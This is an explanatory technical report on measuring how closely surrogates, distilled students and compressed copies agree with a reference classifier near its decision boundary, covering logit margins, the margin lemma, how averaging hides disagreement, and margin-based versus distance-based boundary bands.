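# Measuring how well a simplified model agrees with a classifier near its decision boundary

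## Classifiers, simplified models and the meaning of agreement

A classifier is a function that assigns each input (a photograph, a loan application, a sentence) to one class from a fixed list. People often use a second, simpler model alongside it or in its place, such as a short decision tree that a human can read or a compressed copy that fits on a phone. The usual measure of how well the second model reproduces the first is the share of inputs to which both give the same label. Boundary disagreement is the rate at which the two models give different labels to inputs near the original classifier's decision boundary, where it switches from one label to another. In this report, *f* is the original classifier, also called the reference classifier, and *g* is the simplified model.

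### From scores to a label

Inside most classifiers the label comes last. Given an input *x*, *f* first computes one number per class, and the label is the class with the largest number. These raw class scores are the logits. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, describe every neural classifier this way, whatever its architecture: a function from inputs to *C* logits, one for each class, followed by a step that picks the largest. A further function, the softmax, rescales the logits into probabilities:

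$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i*. The results are positive, sum to one and keep the order of the logits, so the logits and the results give the same label. The results have the form of probabilities, but *f* is calibrated only if they match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 60% of the inputs to which it assigns 0.6.

Take a photograph that *f* must label as fox, dog or cat.

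| Class | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.37 |
| Cat | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The label is fox. The margin, *m*(*x*), is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, here 0.5 in logits and about 0.24 in probabilities. These two margins do not always change together. If the cat's logit rises to 1.4, the logit margin stays at 0.5 but the probability margin falls to 0.18, because the cat, the third class, takes probability from the other two. A margin therefore needs a stated unit. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all three logits doubles the logit margin without changing the label, so a margin of 0.5 may mean something quite different in another classifier.

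The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter *f*'s label. Where the scores vary smoothly with the input, the top two classes tie on the boundary, so the margin is zero. A small margin is therefore a sign that the boundary may be near, but it does not measure the distance to it.

Now suppose a compressed copy *g* computes 1.7 for fox and 1.8 for dog on the same photograph. Neither logit has moved by more than 0.3, yet *g*'s label is dog. An input on which *g* and *f* give different labels is called a flip. On a clearer photograph, with fox at 6.0 and dog at 1.5, the same two shifts would leave fox ahead by 3.9 and the label unchanged. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note more generally that a minimal change may be enough to alter the classification when scores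 are close to the boundary, while a drastic change is needed elsewhere.

### Surrogates, students and compressed copies

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates *f* over all inputs so that people can see roughly how *f* decides. *ReasonX* (2026) shows how to build one in a few lines of code. The code trains a neural network as usual, uses it to label the training inputs, and fits a decision tree of depth at most three to those labels instead of the original ones. Such a tree applies at most three tests to any input and has at most eight leaves, so it fits on a page, but it may be too small to capture how *f* behaves. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that if *f* is complicated, an accurate description of it over all inputs may have to be just as complicated, and then the surrogate is no easier to understand than *f*.

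A local surrogate imitates *f* only around one input, usually to explain why *f* classified that input as it did. The local version of *ReasonX* generates a neighbourhood of similar inputs, labels them with the network and fits a tree to them. The resulting explanation holds only for that one instance. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, does much the same with logistic regression, using 3,000 randomly perturbed inputs around each case. Other methods fall between a local surrogate and one that covers all inputs. Seppäläinen and colleagues generate many local models and keep a handful, and on many problems as few as five of them together emulate *f* faithfully.

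In distillation, engineers train a network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another model, the teacher, which is often larger or an ensemble of several networks. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) recount in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that the first purpose was to get powerful models onto small devices and into controllers that must respond quickly. A student can also serve as an explanation of the teacher if people can interpret its form.

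Pruned and quantised copies are made from *f* itself. Pruning removes parts of it, such as weights, layers or whole trees, and quantisation stores its weights with fewer bits. For language models this is the standard way to save memory and bandwidth, according to Felicio (2026) in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. A language model is also a classifier: at every step its classes are the tokens, or word pieces, in its vocabulary, and under the simplest way of generating text the label is the token with the highest score. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) prune ensembles of decision trees, because a smaller ensemble runs faster and is easier to check for robustness and fairness. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) quantise, prune and distil a single model, Laya, a network of 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage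 by giving each choice a probability.

The effect of a flip depends on how the simplified model is used. A surrogate usually describes *f* while *f* continues to make the decisions, so a flip is an error in the description. A compressed copy replaces *f*, so each flip changes the decision in a case. Yajima and Matsui worry most about settings where other things depend on the original model's decisions, such as automated workflows or fairness checks built around that model.

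### Copying the mistakes

Fidelity is the agreement of *g* with *f*, while accuracy is agreement with the true labels. A model can have either without the other. For example, a bank might have 1,000 loan applications with known outcomes, of which *f* labels 900 correctly. If a surrogate *g* gives the same label as *f* on all 1,000, including the 100 that *f* gets wrong, its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%. An auditor of *f* would want this, because a surrogate that corrected the mistakes would conceal them. Burger also points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors, and that fidelity and accuracy therefore need separate tests.

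Suppose another simplified model also labels 900 applications correctly but errs on a different 100. Its accuracy equals *f*'s, but it disagrees with *f* on 200 applications, the 100 that only *f* gets wrong and the 100 that only the new model gets wrong, so its fidelity is 80%. Yajima and Matsui found a similar gap on a dataset of diabetes diagnoses, where several pruning methods kept accuracy close to that of the original ensemble but differed substantially in fidelity. Conversely, in *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities instead of classes and found surrogates with high fidelity that predicted the data worse than plain linear models trained on it directly.

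Accuracy and agreement constrain each other. If *f* and *g* have error rates $e_f$ and $e_g$, they must disagree on at least $|e_f - e_g|$ of the inputs and can disagree on at most $e_f + e_g$ (or on everything, if that sum exceeds one). Two accurate models will therefore agree most of the time even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, but this does not make the second a better copy of the third. As a control, they distil one student from the teacher and another, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher, and then compare both students with the first teacher. If both students agree with it equally often, the agreement comes from general competence and is little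 evidence of copying.

In one of their experiments, they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, so the student had the capacity to match its teacher. With a small set of images for distillation, the student ended up more accurate than its teacher on the test images, which was possible only because it had not copied the teacher faithfully. As they enlarged the set with artificially generated images, the student's fidelity went up and its accuracy went down.

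### Putting a number on agreement

Global agreement is the share of all inputs, drawn from some stated distribution *D*, on which the two models give the same label. With $\hat{y}_f(x)$ and $\hat{y}_g(x)$ for the labels of *f* and *g*,

$$A_D(f,g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{y}_f(x) = \hat{y}_g(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_f(x_i) = \hat{y}_g(x_i)\right]$$

where the sum runs over *n* sampled inputs and the bracketed indicator is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs no true labels and no access to the inside of either model. One minus this number is the disagreement rate, which also goes by the names of churn and jitter, and which Klabunde and colleagues call particularly popular because it is simple and easy to interpret. Definitions of a flip vary a little. *Accuracy is Not All You Need (2024)*, on compressed language models,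 counts only answers that go from correct to incorrect or back. Under the wider definition here, a change from one wrong answer to another is a flip as well.

The measure is still standard. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) used Stanton and colleagues' average agreement of top labels, which is the formula above, to test whether students that match their teachers more closely also gain more from distillation. They found a strong positive correlation, with agreement always below 100%. In research on explanations, Eshbaugh describes fidelity to the network's predictions as the common measure for surrogates. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) include fidelity among the seven qualities by which they sort metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations. Yajima and Matsui (2026) also define fidelity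 as the share of test inputs with matching labels.

The other common approach compares probabilities. Burger averages the squared difference between the two models' probabilities. Stanton and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows large when *g* gives very little probability to a class that *f* considers likely. Felicio prefers total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across classes. These measures capture differences in confidence that are lost when only labels are compared. As Burger notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 yield the same label in a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.5.

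Comparing probabilities can also miss a change of label. If *f* gives a class 0.51 and *g* gives it 0.49, the label flips although the total variation is only 0.02. If *f* gives 0.99 and *g* gives 0.60, the total variation is 0.39 but the label stays the same. Khan and Tiwari saw the second situation on a large scale when they deleted six layers from Laya. Only 0.9% of its decisions changed on inputs of the kind it was trained on, but its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen constant reduced the error to 3.6% without changing any labels, since such a division cannot reorder the classes. The damage to the probabilities was harmless for someone who acts only on the label, but not for someone who sends low-confidence cases to a human.

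Both approaches average over the distribution *D*, and the choice of *D* can change the result by a factor of ten. Khan and Tiwari stored Laya's weights in a 16-bit format instead of the full 32 bits and counted how many decisions changed. With the same compressed model, 0.2% of decisions changed on synthetic items like those in Laya's training, and 2.2% changed on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Laya does little better than chance on the benchmark questions, so many of its answers there were probably close calls before compression.

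Testing agreement on more inputs does not necessarily make a better test. Some pruning methods for tree ensembles require *g* to match *f* on every input, even contradictory ones. Yajima and Matsui give the example of a defendant in a dataset of criminal records who has both no prior offences and more than three. When they required agreement only on plausible inputs, they could prune a toy ensemble of 30 trees to 4, while the stricter method had to keep 11, at comparable fidelity. Lee and colleagues restrict the inputs differently. They argue that labels are stable far from the decision boundary, so a count over the whole input space may obscure the regions where *f* is most sensitive. They propose measuring disagreement in a neighbourhood of the boundary instead. Each of these choices of inputs gives a legitimate percentage, but the percentages can differ widely for the same pair of models.

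## Why average agreement can hide disagreement where labels change

Global agreement counts every flip equally, wherever it occurs. To see where the flips are, divide the inputs into a band around *f*'s decision boundary and everything outside it. Let β be the share of inputs inside the band, $d_{\text{in}}$ the disagreement rate among them (the boundary disagreement) and $d_{\text{out}}$ the rate among the rest. The global disagreement rate is a weighted sum of the two:

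$$\Pr[\text{flip}] = \beta\, d_{\text{in}} + (1-\beta)\, d_{\text{out}}$$

The last product is the off-boundary disagreement, *r*, which is the probability that an input lies outside the band and *f* and *g* disagree on it.

Suppose 5% of inputs lie in a band near the decision boundary. One surrogate disagrees with *f* on 40% of the inputs in the band and nowhere else, while another disagrees on 2% of inputs both inside and outside it. Among 10,000 inputs, each surrogate disagrees with *f* on 200, but all 200 are in the band for the first surrogate and only 10 are for the second.

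| Surrogate | Flips among 500 band inputs | Flips among 9,500 others | Global agreement | Boundary disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated flips | 200 | 0 | 98% | 40% |
| Scattered flips | 10 | 190 | 98% | 2% |

In general, boundary disagreement can be as high as the global disagreement rate divided by β, up to a maximum of 100%. With 98% global agreement and a band holding 5% of inputs, it can be anywhere from 0 to 40%. If the band holds 2% of inputs or fewer, *g* could disagree with the classifier on every input in the band and still reach at least 98% agreement overall. The limit is tighter for wider bands. If the band holds half the inputs, 98% global agreement guarantees at most 4% disagreement inside it.

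Boundary disagreement doesn't count flips outside the band, so *r* has to be reported as well. The scattered surrogate's boundary disagreement is only 2%, although 190 of its 200 flips fall outside the band. Lee and colleagues make the same split in a proof, but they don't multiply the boundary disagreement by β before adding it to *r*. Their sum is a valid upper limit on global disagreement, but a loose one. For the concentrated surrogate, the sum is 40%, while the true global disagreement is 2%.

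### Dilution in a surrogate for an image classifier

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates that each approximate one yes-or-no decision by an image classifier, such as whether a photograph shows a beagle. They measured balanced fidelity, which averages the agreement on images the classifier accepts and the agreement on images it rejects. Over twenty randomly chosen classes, the surrogates reached 98.9%. But most of the rejected images were easy because they had nothing to do with the class in question.

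The classifier for beagles rejected 4,094 test images, of which 470 (11%) showed other breeds of dog. The surrogate also rejected 92.7% of the other breeds and 99.8% of the remaining images. Weighted by the number of images in each group, its average agreement was 99.0%. In a typical run, the surrogate accepted 41 images that the classifier had rejected, and 34 of them showed other breeds.

Tredowicz and colleagues then ran a harder test, using for each class all 250 validation images from the five classes most similar to it according to the classifier's final layer. On average, the surrogates rejected only 65.3% of the images that the classifier rejected, with rates ranging from 29% for paddles to 96% for rapeseed fields.

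Class similarity only roughly indicates how close an image is to the boundary, so they also sorted the beagle and school-bus test images by the classifier's margin. Agreement was 99–100% on images the classifier rejected by more than 7 on the logit scale, but between 51% and 80% on those it rejected by 3 to 5. The lower range contained 18 images, so its percentages are rough, but the drop fits the larger test on similar classes.

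Averaging can also hide larger probability errors close to the input being explained. Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 inputs near a network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's was 0.1094 in the region closest to the explained input, but 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its labels barely changed the error in the closest region.

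### The margin lemma

Tredowicz and colleagues remark that disagreements concentrate near the classifier's decision boundary, "as for any surrogate of a decision". The mathematical reason to expect this depends on how well the surrogate's scores match the classifier's.

Suppose that at an input *x* every class score of *g* is within ε of the corresponding score of *f*. Then *g* can give a different label only if *f*'s margin at *x* is at most 2ε.

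To prove it, write $s_i$ for *f*'s score for class *i* and $t_i$ for *g*'s. Let *a* be *f*'s label and *b* a different label chosen by *g*. Since *g* prefers *b*, we have $t_b \ge t_a$. Since no score differs by more than ε, we also have $s_a \le t_a + \varepsilon$ and $s_b \ge t_b - \varepsilon$. The margin *m*(*x*) is *f*'s lead over its closest competitor, so it cannot exceed *f*'s lead over *b*. Therefore

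$$m(x) \le s_a - s_b \le (t_a + \varepsilon) - (t_b - \varepsilon) = (t_a - t_b) + 2\varepsilon \le 2\varepsilon$$

The factor of two appears because the winning class's logit can fall by ε while its competitor's rises by ε. In the earlier fox photograph example, no logit moved by more than 0.3, so the label could change only if the margin was at most 0.6. The label did change for the first photograph, which had a margin of 0.5, but it could not have changed for the clearer one, which had a margin of 4.5.

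*FragileFlow* (2026) makes the same argument for a single model whose input changes slightly. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove a version for probabilities, where a label can change only if the probability margin is at most twice the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The lemma gives another reason not to rely on average agreement. If one small ε holds for all inputs and the band consists of every input with a margin of at most 2ε, no flip can occur outside the band. Then *r* is zero, and global disagreement is exactly β times the boundary disagreement. Global agreement is therefore at least 1 − β, however often *g* disagrees with *f* inside the band. For example, if the band holds 1% of inputs, a two-class surrogate that chose between the labels with equal probability inside it would still agree with *f* on about 99.5% of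 all inputs.

A label can change only if the margin is small, but a small margin doesn't guarantee a change. Kasa and colleagues ran text classifiers at reduced numerical precision and varied how many texts the software processed at once. All 375 label changes met the lemma's condition, but only 56.5% of the predictions that met the condition changed.

### When the scores are far apart

The lemma is useful only if ε is small compared with *f*'s usual margins. If *g*'s logits are off by as much as 5, flips can occur at any margin up to 10, which may cover almost every input. A margin between probabilities never exceeds 1, so once ε reaches 0.5 the lemma can't rule out a flip on any input.

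Kasa and colleagues found that large score changes can flip decisions even at wide margins. Text classifiers often process several texts together, and the software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. In their GPT-2 classifiers, this padding shifted the position of every real word, so the model in effect received a different input. Where the logit margin was at least 4, padding still changed 51 of 46,006 two-class decisions and 312 of 74,745 decisions among three or more classes, which a test confined to small margins would have missed. Changes in numerical precision and hardware altered no decisions at such margins in 3.65 million comparisons. The lemma still held for padding, because the logits had moved far enough to allow the flips.

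A short decision tree can fail in a similar way because it gives every input in a leaf the same label. If *f*'s boundary runs through the middle of a leaf, the tree disagrees with *f* on every input in the leaf that falls on one side of the boundary, including inputs far from it with large margins. With a surrogate this crude, there is no reason to expect disagreements to cluster near the boundary, so the search for them should cover the whole input space.

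A small average error is not enough to satisfy the lemma either, since one badly approximated input can flip at a large margin. Göring, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that works with typical errors instead. In *The Sign Code* (2026), they simplify a network by keeping only whether each neuron in its last hidden layer is positive or negative and replacing the neuron's size with an average. For each input, let *Z* be the simplified model's lead divided by the typical size of the error in that lead, taking the competing class for which this ratio is smallest. With *C* classes,

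$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le (C-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Z(x)^{-2}\right]$$

If *Z* were 10 for every input, disagreement could not exceed 1% with two classes or 9% with ten. In the ten-class experiments, networks with one hidden layer had a median *Z* below 0.23 even with 4,096 neurons. At that value the bound is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Even a tight bound limits only how many flips there are, not where they occur.

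### A test on three decision tasks

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, apply a version of the lemma to a surrogate meant to explain a network's decisions in terms of its training cases. Their networks score three actions and choose the one with the highest score. To build the surrogate, they freeze the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its scores. For each action, they then fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the action's payoff from that list. The fitted score for a new input is a weighted sum of the payoffs in the training cases, so a user can see which cases favoured the chosen action and which counted against it.

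Their certificate uses the surrogate's margin. Let ε(*x*) be the largest difference between the network's scores and the surrogate's at input *x*. If the surrogate's top-scoring action leads every other by more than 2ε(*x*), the network must choose the same action. The proof is the one above with *f* and *g* exchanged. In one example, about how high to bid in an electricity market, the surrogate's score for the low bid led by 7.99, and its largest score error was 1.29. The lead exceeded the required 2.57, so the two models had to agree.

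The experiments use three tasks with real inputs and payoffs invented for the study. The bidding task uses 2017 demand data from PJM, an American grid operator, and its actions are low, medium and high bids. Adult Income uses census records, and its actions are conservative, standard and expanded approval. Default Credit uses credit-card client records, and its actions are reduce, maintain and increase. The figures are averages over five training runs.

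| Task | Overall agreement | Share of inputs certified | Agreement on uncertified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 0.992 | 0.955 | 0.826 |
| Adult Income | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.791 |
| Default Credit | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.787 |

The weighted sum explains the gap between the columns. In the bidding task, 4.5% of inputs had no certificate, and the models disagreed on 17.4% of those, or 0.8% of all inputs. A user who saw only the overall agreement of 0.992 would not know that the explanation matched the wrong action about one time in six for an identifiable group of inputs.

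The models agreed on every certified input in every run, as the theorem guarantees. Yan and colleagues therefore note that the concentration of disagreements among uncertified inputs "follows from this partition". The experiment's empirical findings are how many inputs were certified and how often the models disagreed on the rest. The disagreement rate is uncertain for Default Credit, where the 95% interval for agreement on uncertified inputs runs from 0.659 to 0.915.

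The uncertified inputs are also not quite the same as those near the network's boundary. If every score is within ε(*x*), the two models' margins differ by at most 2ε(*x*), so an uncertified input has a network margin of at most 4ε(*x*). That margin is therefore small where the surrogate is accurate, but it may be large where the surrogate is inaccurate.

This surrogate also had an unusual advantage because the network computes its scores linearly from the same hidden layer, so a linear model fitted there can match it very closely. In a separate artificial task, Yan and colleagues could certify 94.3% of inputs with the trained layer, 40.4% with random features in its place and 3.0% with the raw inputs. Most human-readable surrogates start from the raw inputs, so they are more likely to resemble the raw-input case.

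A further practical limitation is that computing ε(*x*) requires the network's scores at *x*, and anyone who has those scores can read off the network's label and compare it directly. The certificate adds a measure of how much room there was for error. Guaranteeing agreement on inputs that nobody has yet run through *f* would require a limit on the score error that is known in advance to hold there.

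### Dilution and cancellation

So far the trouble has been dilution, in which the average counts every flip but mixes the few inputs near the boundary with many easy ones. Comparing accuracies hides flips by another route, cancellation. As with the two equally accurate loan models, a new mistake by *g* offsets an old one that it corrects:

$$\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(f) = \Pr[\text{wrong} \to \text{right}] - \Pr[\text{right} \to \text{wrong}]$$

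Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on a task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models differed on which items they got right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 0.58 percentage points apart, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong from one version to the other, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right.

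Gains and losses in accuracy cancel most closely where margins are small. Suppose a calibrated two-class *f* assigns 0.51 to its chosen label, a probability margin of 0.02. If *g* flips the label on 1,000 such inputs without using any extra information about the true labels, it will on average make 510 correct answers wrong and 490 wrong answers right, a net loss of only 20 correct answers. In general, the expected loss of accuracy per flip equals the probability margin, so flips on near-ties barely change accuracy, however many there are.

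Comparing the two models' labels input by input removes cancellation, but removing dilution also requires a separate count for the band. Restricting the inputs to the band without comparing labels leaves cancellation in place. Lee and colleagues suggest accuracy on inputs near the boundary as a practical estimate of fidelity there. This is sound if "accuracy" means agreement with *f*'s labels, but if it means agreement with the true labels, gains and losses cancel again, and they are most nearly equal in this region.

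## What counts as near the boundary

To measure disagreement near *f*'s boundary, we must first decide which inputs belong to the band around it. The most direct way is to measure each input's distance from the boundary. That distance is usually impractical to compute for a neural network, so people use *f*'s margin instead, which can produce a very different band.

### The boundary and the distance band

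Lee and colleagues construct the decision boundary from pairs of classes. The pairwise boundary between classes *i* and *j* is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch *f*'s label from one to the other:

$$\mathcal{B}_{ij} = \{x : \text{for every } \eta > 0 \text{ some } x' \text{ has } \rho(x,x') < \eta \text{ and } \{\hat{y}_f(x), \hat{y}_f(x')\} = \{i,j\}\}$$

Here ρ is a metric, which measures the distance between two inputs. The whole decision boundary, $\mathcal{B}$, is the union of the pairwise boundaries. An input is on the boundary only if at least two classes tie for the highest score. If dog and cat tie at 1.5 while fox scores 2.0, the input is not on the boundary, because a very small change to it leaves the label as fox.

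Each piece of the boundary typically has one dimension fewer than the input space, like a line on a sheet of paper, as Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) explain in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. A randomly drawn input will almost never fall exactly on it, so a test needs a band with some width. The distance band of width τ is

$$\mathcal{N}_\tau = \{x : \text{dist}(x,\mathcal{B}) \le \tau\}, \qquad \text{dist}(x,\mathcal{B}) = \inf_{z \in \mathcal{B}} \rho(x,z)$$

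The infimum is the distance to the closest boundary point, whichever pair of classes meets there. The band depends only on *f*, so it is the same for every simplified model tested.

### Choosing the metric and the width

The choice of metric can change which of two inputs is closer to the boundary. The table compares two ways of altering a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

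| Metric | What it measures | Every value changes by 8/255 | One value changes by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of all changes | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |

Suppose photograph A reaches the boundary only if many pixels change slightly, and photograph B only if a few pixels change a lot. An ℓ∞ band of width 0.1 contains A but not B, while an ℓ2 band of width 1 contains B but not A. For loan applications, which ones count as near also depends on units, since a difference of 1,000 dollars becomes a difference of 1 when income is recorded in thousands. In text, a word either changes or does not, so arbitrarily small changes are possible only in the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words.

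The width of the band matters as much. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) plots the share of inputs that a network still labels correctly when an adversary may make any change up to size ε. The correctly labeled inputs that such a change can cause the network to mislabel are those in its distance band of width ε. The curves of different networks can cross, so one classifier may have fewer inputs near its boundary than another at one width but more at a different width. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε away from the usual reference value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2. All ten networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

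### The margin band

Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks, whereas the margin takes a single run of *f*. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the distance band with the margin band, all inputs whose logit margin is at most κ:

$$\mathcal{M}_\kappa = \{x : m(x) \le \kappa\}$$

One can set κ to a number fixed in advance, such as 1 logit, or to whatever cutoff captures a fixed share *q* of the sample. Lee and colleagues define the band by a fixed κ, but in their experiments they take the 20% of inputs with the lowest margins.

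The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. For example, *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" for the distance in input space and "logit margin" for the gap between scores.

### A large margin guarantees distance

A margin translates into a distance if there is a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let *i* be *f*'s label at *x*, and let $G_j(x) = s_i(x) - s_j(x)$ be its lead over class *j*. Suppose that no lead changes by more than *L* per unit of distance from *x*. Such an *L* is a Lipschitz constant. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves in a few lines that the label then cannot change within a distance of *m*(*x*)/*L*. Every lead is at least *m*(*x*) at the start, so at another input *z*

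$$G_j(z) \ge G_j(x) - L\,\rho(x,z) \ge m(x) - L\,\rho(x,z)$$

The right-hand side stays positive while ρ(*x*, *z*) is below *m*(*x*)/*L*, so class *i* keeps its lead over every other class. Therefore

$$\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{B}) \ge \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

For the clear fox photograph, which has a margin of 4.5, the boundary would be at least 1.5 away if *L* were 3. If the limit on the rate holds only within some radius of *x*, the guaranteed distance cannot exceed that radius. If *L* limits each logit separately, the guaranteed distance halves to *m*(*x*)/(2*L*), for the same reason that the margin lemma has a factor of two.

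An input with a small margin may still be far from the boundary. *L* is only an upper limit on how fast the lead can shrink, and the lead may shrink much more slowly or not at all. If *L* holds everywhere, every input in the distance band of width τ also lies in the margin band with κ = *L*τ. But that margin band may also include many inputs far from the boundary, or even all the data, because *L* must cover the steepest part of the network. An exact *L* is very hard to compute, so a guaranteed value is usually too high.

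The limit also doesn't guarantee that inputs with smaller margins are closer to the boundary, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. With *L* = 10, an input at distance 1 may have a margin of 8 while another at distance 2 has a margin of 3. Both margins are below *L* times the distance, but the input with the smaller margin is twice as far from the boundary.

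### Estimating the distance from the slope

If *f* separates two classes by the sign of **w** · *x* + *b*, the boundary is flat, and the Euclidean distance from *x* to it is exactly |**w** · *x* + *b*| divided by the length of **w**. For example, if |**w** · *x* + *b*| is 20 and **w** has length 5, the distance is 4. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) restates this standard result as a lemma.

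For other classifiers, the same division gives a first-order estimate, which treats each lead as though it kept falling at its present steepest rate:

$$\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{B}) \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{s_i(x) - s_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla s_i(x) - \nabla s_j(x) \rVert}$$

The gradient ∇ lists how fast a score changes with each input value. For ℓ2 distances, the denominator is the ordinary length of the difference between the two gradients, and for ℓ∞ distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of that difference's entries. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses this approximation for each pair of classes.

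People often shorten the formula to margin divided by gradient length and apply it only to the runner-up, but the boundary with another class may be closer. In the first fox photograph, dog trails fox by 0.5 and cat trails it by 3.0. If the gradient of the fox–dog lead has length 1 and the gradient of the fox–cat lead has length 10, the estimated distances are 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for cat, so the closest boundary is probably with cat, the third-place class.

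The estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input *x*, and its lead for class 1 over class 2 is 0.1 + *x*². At *x* = 0.1, the lead is 0.11 and the slope is 0.2, so the estimated distance is 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55. But the classifier has no boundary, because the lead never falls below 0.1.

For real networks the error is often moderate, and repeating the step reduces it. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced a method that moves to the estimated boundary, recomputes the slopes there and moves again until the label changes. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) reports that, on ImageNet photographs, an ordinary network needed five such steps and a network of the same design trained to resist small changes needed three. The paper attributes the difference to the second network's more linear behaviour.

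Flat regions are a worse problem, because a method that follows the gradient has no direction to move in when the gradient is zero. In networks that Burfitt and colleagues trained well past their best test performance, the gradient of the training loss was often so small far from the boundary that the computer returned zero. Logits are safer than probabilities here, since probabilities level off near 0 and 1 even where the logits are still changing.

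Unlike the Lipschitz bound, the first-order estimate may be too high or too low. A search such as DeepFool's gives a firm upper limit on the distance, because the boundary must lie somewhere between the original input and an altered input with a different label. A failed search doesn't establish any limit, so Scionis and colleagues run several kinds of search on each input and keep the shortest distance found.

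### How well the two orders match

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin and distance must rank all inputs in the same order for every distance band of width τ to have a margin cutoff κ that selects the same inputs. They compared the two rankings in 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks trained to resist small input changes, using a search to estimate the ℓ∞ distances.

The Kendall correlation between the rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. If there are no ties, margin and distance rank the same image as closer in about 92% of pairs at 0.85 and 64% at 0.28, compared with 50% by chance. Thirty of the networks scored at least 0.68. The correlation did not depend on how robust a network was, so it needs to be checked for each *f*, and the error from swapping one band for the other varies with it.

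### Multiplying the logits by ten

Multiplying all of *f*'s logits by 10 makes every margin ten times larger but does not move the boundary, so a band with a fixed κ can end up empty. The first fox photograph's margin goes from 0.5 to 5, which takes it out of the band with κ = 1, along with every other input whose margin was above 0.1. The ratio *m*(*x*)/*L* and the first-order estimate do not change, because the slopes also grow tenfold.

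Such rescaling is routine. For example, Khan and Tiwari's correction of Laya's confidence would have changed which inputs fall in any band with a fixed κ.

Selecting a fixed share of inputs with the lowest logit margins gives the same set after all logits are multiplied by a positive constant, because the order of the margins stays the same. With probability margins and more than two classes, the order can change. For example, an input with logits 0.5, 0 and −10 has a probability margin of 0.245, and one with logits 0.6, 0 and 0 has a margin of 0.215, so the second appears closer to the boundary. After the logits are multiplied by 10, the margins are 0.987 and 0.993, so the first appears closer.

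Measuring distance inside the network doesn't avoid this problem. *Predicting the Generalization Gap* notes that rescaling the layers of a common type of network can change the distances to the boundary in its hidden layers without changing any of its labels. Only distances between the inputs themselves are unaffected by this rescaling.

### Low margins with no label change nearby

Suppose *f* is a forest of 100 decision trees that vote on a loan. Each tree splits applicants by thresholds, so the vote is constant within a box of similar applications and jumps at the edges. If the vote in a large box is 51 to 49, every application in it has a vote margin of 0.02, even if it is far from any application with a different label. An application near an edge can have a large margin and still be close to one with a different label. If most trees split at the same income, a difference of one dollar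 could turn a vote of 90 to 10 into 10 to 90. Neither formula helps with a forest, because the slope is zero inside each box and no finite *L* holds across the jumps.

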